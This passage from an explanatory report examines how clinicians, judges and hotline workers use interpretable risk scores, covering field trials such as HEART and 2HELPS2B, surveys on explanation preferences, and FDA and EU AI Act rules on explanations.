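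Surprisingly, none of the 101 low-scoring patients had seizures either. Sixteen had a score of 0, 47 a score of 1 and 38 a score of 2, so at the published risks about 16 of the 101 should have had seizures. The Texas patients may have been less ill than those used to build the score, since many were on ordinary wards, or staff may have assigned the scores differently. Either way, the published risks did not fit this group well, and a study of 101 patients at unusually low risk is weak evidence that shorter recordings are safe elsewhere.

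All 18 patients with seizures were in neurocritical care, so safety matters most there. A 2025 North Carolina study by Aseem and colleagues looked at critically ill patients. UNC School of Medicine says it aimed to find out whether 2HELPS2B can guide how long to record while still detecting seizures. To settle the question, hospitals would need to randomise patients to standard or score-based recording times, then keep recording both groups for the full period, showing doctors the extra data only if a seizure occurred. This would show how many seizures the shorter recordings miss.

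### Chest pain and the HEART score

A larger trial tested the HEART score, a simple score for chest pain, in emergency departments. The score gives zero, one or two points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0 to 3 means the risk is low and the doctor can consider sending the patient home early.

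*Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain in the Emergency Department* (Poldervaart et al., 2017) reports a trial of 3,648 patients at nine Dutch hospitals. It was a stepped-wedge trial, meaning that all the hospitals began with usual care and switched to the score at different times, in random order. Because some hospitals used the score while others did not, the researchers could separate its effect from changes that affected all of them, which was not possible in the Texas comparison.

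Major cardiac events within six weeks were 1.3 percentage points less common with the score, and the trial ruled out an increase of more than three points, as it was designed to do. Among patients with low scores, 2.0% had such an event. The score did not significantly change how many patients went home early, returned to the emergency department or saw their general practitioner. Doctors hesitated to send low-risk patients home or skip further tests. The trial therefore supports the score's safety as doctors used it, but does not show whether it would be safe if they followed it more closely.

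A smaller American trial changed decisions much more. In *The HEART Pathway Randomized Trial* (2015), Mahler and colleagues assigned 282 patients at one hospital to usual care or to a procedure that combined the HEART score with a second troponin test three hours later. With the procedure, 40% of patients went home early, compared with 18% under usual care. None of the patients it identified for early discharge had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The second test may have reassured doctors more than a score alone did. The American hospital's usual care may also have included more unnecessary admissions, leaving more room for improvement. The trial had too few patients to rule out a small increase in missed heart problems.

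Doctors could follow the calculation in both trials, so that can't explain why decisions changed in only one of them. Neither trial had a group of doctors who received only the risk level.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a natural experiment on whether experts can recognize wrong scores. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a call requires an investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. For some time, the tool miscalculated some inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

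De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared the scores the workers had seen with the ones they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Participants in laboratory experiments often failed to distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones.

The screen showed workers the score but not how each input contributed to it, so their success can't be due to an explanation of the calculation. They knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records, and probably noticed when a score did not fit. An interpretable display might have made the fault easier to find by showing the incorrect inputs. But it might also have given workers plausible reasons to accept a wrong score, as written explanations sometimes did in the skin-cancer experiment.

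A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the model would have produced with correct inputs, so a "correct" score can still be a poor prediction for a particular child. The workers' behaviour shows that they could resist one kind of technical error, but not that they could identify cases where the model itself was mistaken or that their decisions made children safer.

### Skill over time

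Field studies can also show whether experts lose skills when they rely on an aid. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. In colonoscopies done without the system, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% during the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

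The doctors may have become less attentive without a program to highlight polyps. But the study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so the drop may reflect a change in habits they could quickly reverse.

The polyp detector is opaque, and no comparable field study of an interpretable aid seems to have been published. The effect on experts' skills may depend more on which part of the work the model takes over than on whether it is interpretable. Specialists who use 2HELPS2B still have to find each pattern in the EEG, so they keep practising that skill, though they may get less practice at weighing the patterns. ProtoPMed-EEG classifies the recording for them, so it could weaken their pattern recognition much as the polyp detector may have done, even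 though it shows its prototypes.

Experts might also learn from an interpretable aid. Hanson's growing ability to guess the PSA scores suggests that he was learning how the scoring system worked, though nobody tested his guesses. In online experiments on nutrition, Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, found that people learned more when they saw an explanation and had to reach their own conclusion than when they also saw a recommendation. A field study could test whether experts learn by giving them a scoring system for several months, then withdrawing it and measuring whether they weigh the evidence better or worse than before. It would also need a group that received only the recommendation, because experts can learn from repeated predictions without seeing the reasons.

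### Why experts depart from advice they can follow

In Utah, Texas and the Dutch hospitals, experts often departed from advice based on calculations that anyone could check by hand. One reason is that they had goals the model left out. Under Wisconsin law, a commissioner can set cash bail only as high as necessary to ensure the defendant appears in court. Hanson gave little weight to the PSA's violence flag, partly because violence has less to do with whether someone appears at the next hearing. He also suspected that the recommendations came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence. He found the definition of violent crime odd because it could include a shove but not firing a gun into a building. These objections are reasonable, and he could make them because he could see how the aid worked.

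Experts also have information that the model doesn't use. In Dane County, the commissioner read a police officer's account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer could tell him about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. The Texas doctors knew when a patient was heavily sedated or had just received a large dose of anti-seizure medication, both of which can hide warning signs in an EEG. But the comparisons of experts and formulas since Meehl suggest that extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision.

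Some experts don't learn how a published calculation works. Judge Nicholas McNamara, who reviewed some bail decisions later in the process, gave the PSA's violence flag little weight because he did not know how it was calculated. Most of his colleagues did not consult the printouts, so the PSA's simplicity made no difference to them. A hospital or court that adopts an interpretable model therefore has to teach people how it works and put the calculation where they will see it.

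A busy expert may follow the score when a case is borderline. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing at which the prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail for a defendant who had three pending cases and had missed a court date. Commissioner Asmus called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation for a signature bond. If the score mostly affects cases like this one, it can change a noticeable share of decisions without changing many outcomes, because the two options are about equally good.

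Experts may also depart from the advice because they expect more blame for being too lenient than for being too cautious. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public may hear about it, but if the judge imposes needless bail, no one can prove that the person would have behaved well. A doctor who sends home a patient with a heart attack may be sued, while an unnecessary night in hospital rarely leads to a lawsuit. None of these field studies measured how much the fear of blame affected decisions, but that fear would help explain why the Dutch doctors kept testing low-risk patients and why the Utah judges so often imposed bail when the recommendation was release.

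The same imbalance makes it hard for judges to learn from experience. They find out about some of the people they released too readily, but almost never about those who would have behaved well without cash bail. They could become more cautious over the years even if most of their mistakes came from being too cautious already. Seeing how a risk score adds up doesn't correct this, because judges are missing information about outcomes. A court could provide some of it by telling them how often people with each score appeared in court and stayed out of trouble after release.

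## What experts and regulators ask of explanations

Jason Hanson, the court commissioner in the Dane County trial, was sure that the PSA improved his decisions, but the trial found no effect on outcomes. Studies that ask experts about explanations have a similar problem, because an expert who calls an explanation "good" could mean any of four things:

| Meaning | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|
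| I like it | Ask people which explanation they prefer |
| I understand it | Have people predict the model's output for a new case |
| It makes me trust the aid | Ask people, or record how often they follow the aid |
| It helps me decide better | Compare people's final decisions with the correct answers |

Surveys usually rely on ratings of liking, understanding and trust, and often don't check whether decisions were correct. High ratings can mislead because people may think they understand a model when they don't, and more trust is only an improvement if the aid is trustworthy.

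### What clinicians say they want

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians from two US university health systems. They reviewed five synthetic patients whom a neural network had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours, and saw three explanations of each prediction in random order. An attribution list showed how much each measurement had raised the risk, much as SHAP does. A counterfactual showed which measurements would have to change for the patient to leave the high-risk group. A rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group.

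After each explanation, participants rated their agreement with three statements from −2 to 2:

| Statement | Attribution list | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The attribution list received the highest ratings each time, but the gaps were small and were no longer significant when participants rated the three types again at the end. Thirty of the 39 participants preferred to see only the few most important measurements, and 18 wanted several types of explanation together. Physicians considered explanations more important after trying them, while nurses' views did not change, perhaps because nurses more often follow set protocols.

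Brown and colleagues conclude that explanations can improve decisions, but they did not test whether any decision was correct. Participants ranked the five measurements they considered most important and could change the ranking after each explanation. They changed it most after the attribution list, but the list's length may explain this. It had 5.6 measurements on average, compared with 3.8 in each of the other two explanations, because the researchers had added any measurement that those explanations used. An expert had also confirmed that all five patients looked seriously ill, so the survey did not test whether participants would have trusted a false alarm just as readily.

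Psychologists at a Danish online clinic wanted similar things. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with them as they tried a model that estimates which of four treatments suits a new patient. They liked seeing how uncertain the model was, which answers counted for and against each treatment, and scores in a familiar format. But they would trust it only for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview, and they wanted continuing evidence of its performance.

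### A preferred explanation and a wrong prediction

An Italian study shows how far preference and performance can diverge. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten doctors in Pavia the cases of ten real patients each who had come to the emergency department with COVID-19, along with predictions of whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. One model was an interpretable Bayesian network. The other was opaque, and the doctors saw post-hoc explanations of it in the form of a SHAP chart and a small decision tree.

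The doctors liked the SHAP chart best and rated it highest for being easy to understand and for helping them "take a proper decision". The Bayesian network came last on both ratings, although it was the only one of the three explanations that showed a model's own calculation. Two doctors who thought aloud as they worked often skipped the network because they could not make sense of it. A model is interpretable only to people who can read it, and a short training video was apparently not enough to teach these doctors how.

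The researchers had chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and the doctors knew that some would be. The doctors still agreed with 86 of the 100 predictions they judged, so they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. They missed most of the errors even though they said the explanations helped them decide. Their stated trust in AI was also a poor guide to how often they would agree with it. The two doctors who had described themselves as sceptical of AI each agreed with 90% of the predictions.

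The study probably makes the doctors look somewhat worse than they were. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of those patients were borderline cases. All the correct predictions also came first, which gave the doctors little reason for suspicion before the errors began. Because every doctor saw all three explanations before answering, the study can't show whether any of them caused the high agreement, and the doctors might have agreed just as often with a prediction alone.

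### When clinicians want a reason

Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction, which worries researchers more than it seems to worry clinicians. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed these clinicians the cases of two patients whom a model had correctly flagged as about to deteriorate, with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm was the main factor according to one method and was missing from the other method's list.

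The clinicians did not much mind a bad explanation as long as the alert was right, since they would examine the patient either way. Six of them said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. This is sensible for an alert that only prompts someone to look at a patient, because a bad explanation does little harm if the clinician then does a full examination. One senior doctor would rely on such a tool to decide whom to see first but not which drug to give.

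Clinicians on a ward don't know in advance whether an alert is right. Both alerts in the interviews were correct, so the study doesn't show whether a strange explanation would help a clinician recognise a false one. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that users need explanations less as they gain experience with a tool. That is plausible, but they interviewed each person only once, and only two of the 14 mentioned that clinical experience affects how much explanation people need.

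Clinicians may also want reasons mainly when a prediction surprises them. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The participants tried a mock-up that showed the risk that treatment would stop controlling the virus and explained it with LIME. Wu and colleagues report that participants wanted more explanation when the prediction differed from their own view. They quote only one participant in support, who said they would look for the reason if they disagreed with the risk level, but probably not if it matched their impression.

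Reading explanations only after a disagreement saves time but misses some errors. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the expert and the model disagree on 30. An expert who opens the explanation only in those cases skips the other 70, including all ten in which both are wrong. A wrongly entered lab value that confirms the expert's impression would go unnoticed.

Some of the HIV staff also wanted reasons to help them decide what to do next. One clinician imagined a patient with a 67% risk, of which 15 percentage points came from homelessness, and said that a social worker could then look for housing. Housing may well help, but LIME describes only the model, so it can't show how much. Clinicians who ask for "actionable" explanations often need an estimate of what an intervention would change, like the one the proposed triage score for bail is meant to provide.

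### The US test: can the professional review the basis?

In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether software is subject to medical-device regulation at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and these can include software. A 2016 law exempts some software for health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not legally binding. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four conditions:

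1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as the trace of an electrocardiogram.
2. It uses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

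For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, which data they used and how well the software performed. For each patient, the software should show the relevant information and flag problems such as missing inputs. The FDA adds that professionals can review a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to that patient.

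These recommendations do not strictly require an interpretable model. They apply to software of any complexity, proprietary or not, and much of the recommended information is about data and validation. A scoring system can meet them easily because the developer can print the whole calculation. An opaque model with good documentation might also qualify, though it would be harder to show professionals how it reached a particular recommendation.

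The other conditions exclude several of the models described earlier, however good their explanations are. ProtoPMed-EEG analyses a signal and IAIA-BL analyses an image, so both would still count as devices. Software that only adds up the 2HELPS2B items a specialist has ticked has a better chance of not counting as a device, because the FDA treats a professional's written findings in a report as medical information.

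The FDA also considers urgency, because it believes a professional who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more likely to follow it uncritically. Its guidance gives the example of software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this software if it predicts long-term risk, but does if it predicts risk over the next 24 hours. The model in the survey by Brown and colleagues also predicts 24 hours ahead, so it would probably count as a device whichever explanation clinicians preferred. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not made clear when a decision is "time-critical".

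The FDA's test checks whether software is meant to let a professional review its advice, but not whether professionals who review it catch mistakes. This is a weakness because software that passes avoids the FDA's review of devices, so the professional's own review has to partly replace it. The doctors in Pavia had time, training and three explanations, and still accepted most of the wrong predictions. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability. Such usability tests would be much more informative if they included wrong recommendations and counted how many of them the users rejected.

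The FDA has been loosening its policy. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the agency issued the first of its two January revisions without asking for public comment, and that its commissioner described the aim as cutting unnecessary regulation. The agency has not settled its approach to newer systems, and in August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI and how to evaluate them before and after they go on sale.

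### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies some systems as "high-risk" and sets requirements for them. Good explanations don't exempt a system from regulation. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, certain uses in courts and the triage of emergency patients. AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, is also high-risk.

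Three articles deal with explanations:

- **Article 13 (transparency)** requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations.
- **Article 14 (human oversight)** requires a design that lets people understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.
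- **Article 86 (right to an explanation)** lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that made the decision has to explain what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Bergomi and colleagues overstate the Act when they write that it will require every AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning. Article 13 requires output that users can interpret, which a developer may be able to achieve without an interpretable model. Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III, so a patient whose doctor relied on an AI medical device would often have no right to an explanation under it. Article 86 also focuses on the decision, so a court could perhaps comply without showing how the model calculated a score.

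Most of these duties do not apply yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* gives 27 July 2026 as the date on which the change took effect. The timetable is now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General date for the Act, including Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
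| Articles 13 and 14, for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for medical devices and other products | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement did not change the right to an explanation in Article 86, so under the general date in *Article 113* the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so people probably cannot use the right before then. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

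### Reasons to require explanations even if accuracy stays the same

People who are subject to a decision may need an explanation to contest it. For example, a defendant might have four points on the PSA's scale for missing court, two of them for a missed court date that a clerk recorded by mistake. If the defence lawyer discovers the error, she can show that the correct total is two without knowing any statistics. She could also object to the policy by arguing that a missed date shouldn't count for twice as much as a conviction. Both arguments require her to know how the score is calculated.

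Faithfulness matters more here than for an expert who only wants to check one answer. If a post-hoc explanation names the wrong factor, the lawyer will waste time disputing a factor that did not affect the score. Short models also leave less to dispute, because fewer entries can be wrong. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 9% of nine-item forms contain a mistake, compared with the 73% calculated earlier for COMPAS's 130 answers.

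Explanations also support accountability. In a Dane County hearing that Commissioner Asmus described as a close call, the PSA's recommendation seems to have decided the outcome. If it had come from an opaque model, he could only have cited the recommendation itself to explain why he chose that outcome. Blackman and Veerapen report that the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed explicability as a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

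Another reason to ask for explanations is that they can reveal errors, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia data. They can do this even if seeing an explanation on the screen doesn't help a doctor make better decisions. But someone needs the time and authority to examine the model, so errors could go unnoticed under a law that only guarantees explanations to busy users.

### Reasons not to require them

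An explanation can reassure people without protecting them from a model's errors. In ratings collected by Brown and colleagues, explanations raised clinicians' trust in a model, although the explanations contained no evidence about how often it was right. A legal duty to explain could make this worse if developers can meet it with any plausible text. Developers would then have a reason to choose the explanations that users like best, and the ones users liked best in Pavia did not show the model's own calculation. A defendant who receives a convincing reason that does not reflect the model's calculation might even drop a justified appeal.

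Explanations also take time to read. The two doctors who thought aloud spent 17 seconds on an average SHAP chart and over 30 on a decision tree. At 17 seconds per chart, an expert with 2,000 cases a year would spend about nine hours a year on SHAP charts. That is reasonable for a decision about a hospital bed but less so for an alert that fires many times a day. Developers also have to design, test and document the explanations, and this work may delay a useful aid or keep it off the market.

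The most serious objection is London's argument that good evidence of performance may be enough without an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen add that many arguments for explanations treat an opaque aid as if it made the decision alone. A doctor who uses one still has the patient's history and other tests, and can use them to explain the treatment. Patients may not need the model's reasoning either. Doctors already diagnose conditions whose cause nobody knows, and patients can still weigh the benefits and harms of treatment.

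This objection is stronger in hospitals than in courts. A patient and a doctor usually both want an accurate diagnosis, so a patient could reasonably prefer an opaque test that is right more often. A defendant faces a state that may lock them up, and is entitled to challenge the grounds for its decision. Evidence that a score is accurate on average does not help someone whose own record contains a mistake, and it does not show whether age or an old conviction should count against a person.

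Even in hospitals, the objection holds only if developers have tested the model in practice, not just on past records, and keep checking it afterwards. An explanation can't replace these tests and checks, so a hospital that lacks such evidence should be reluctant to use the model, even if the doctors like its explanations.
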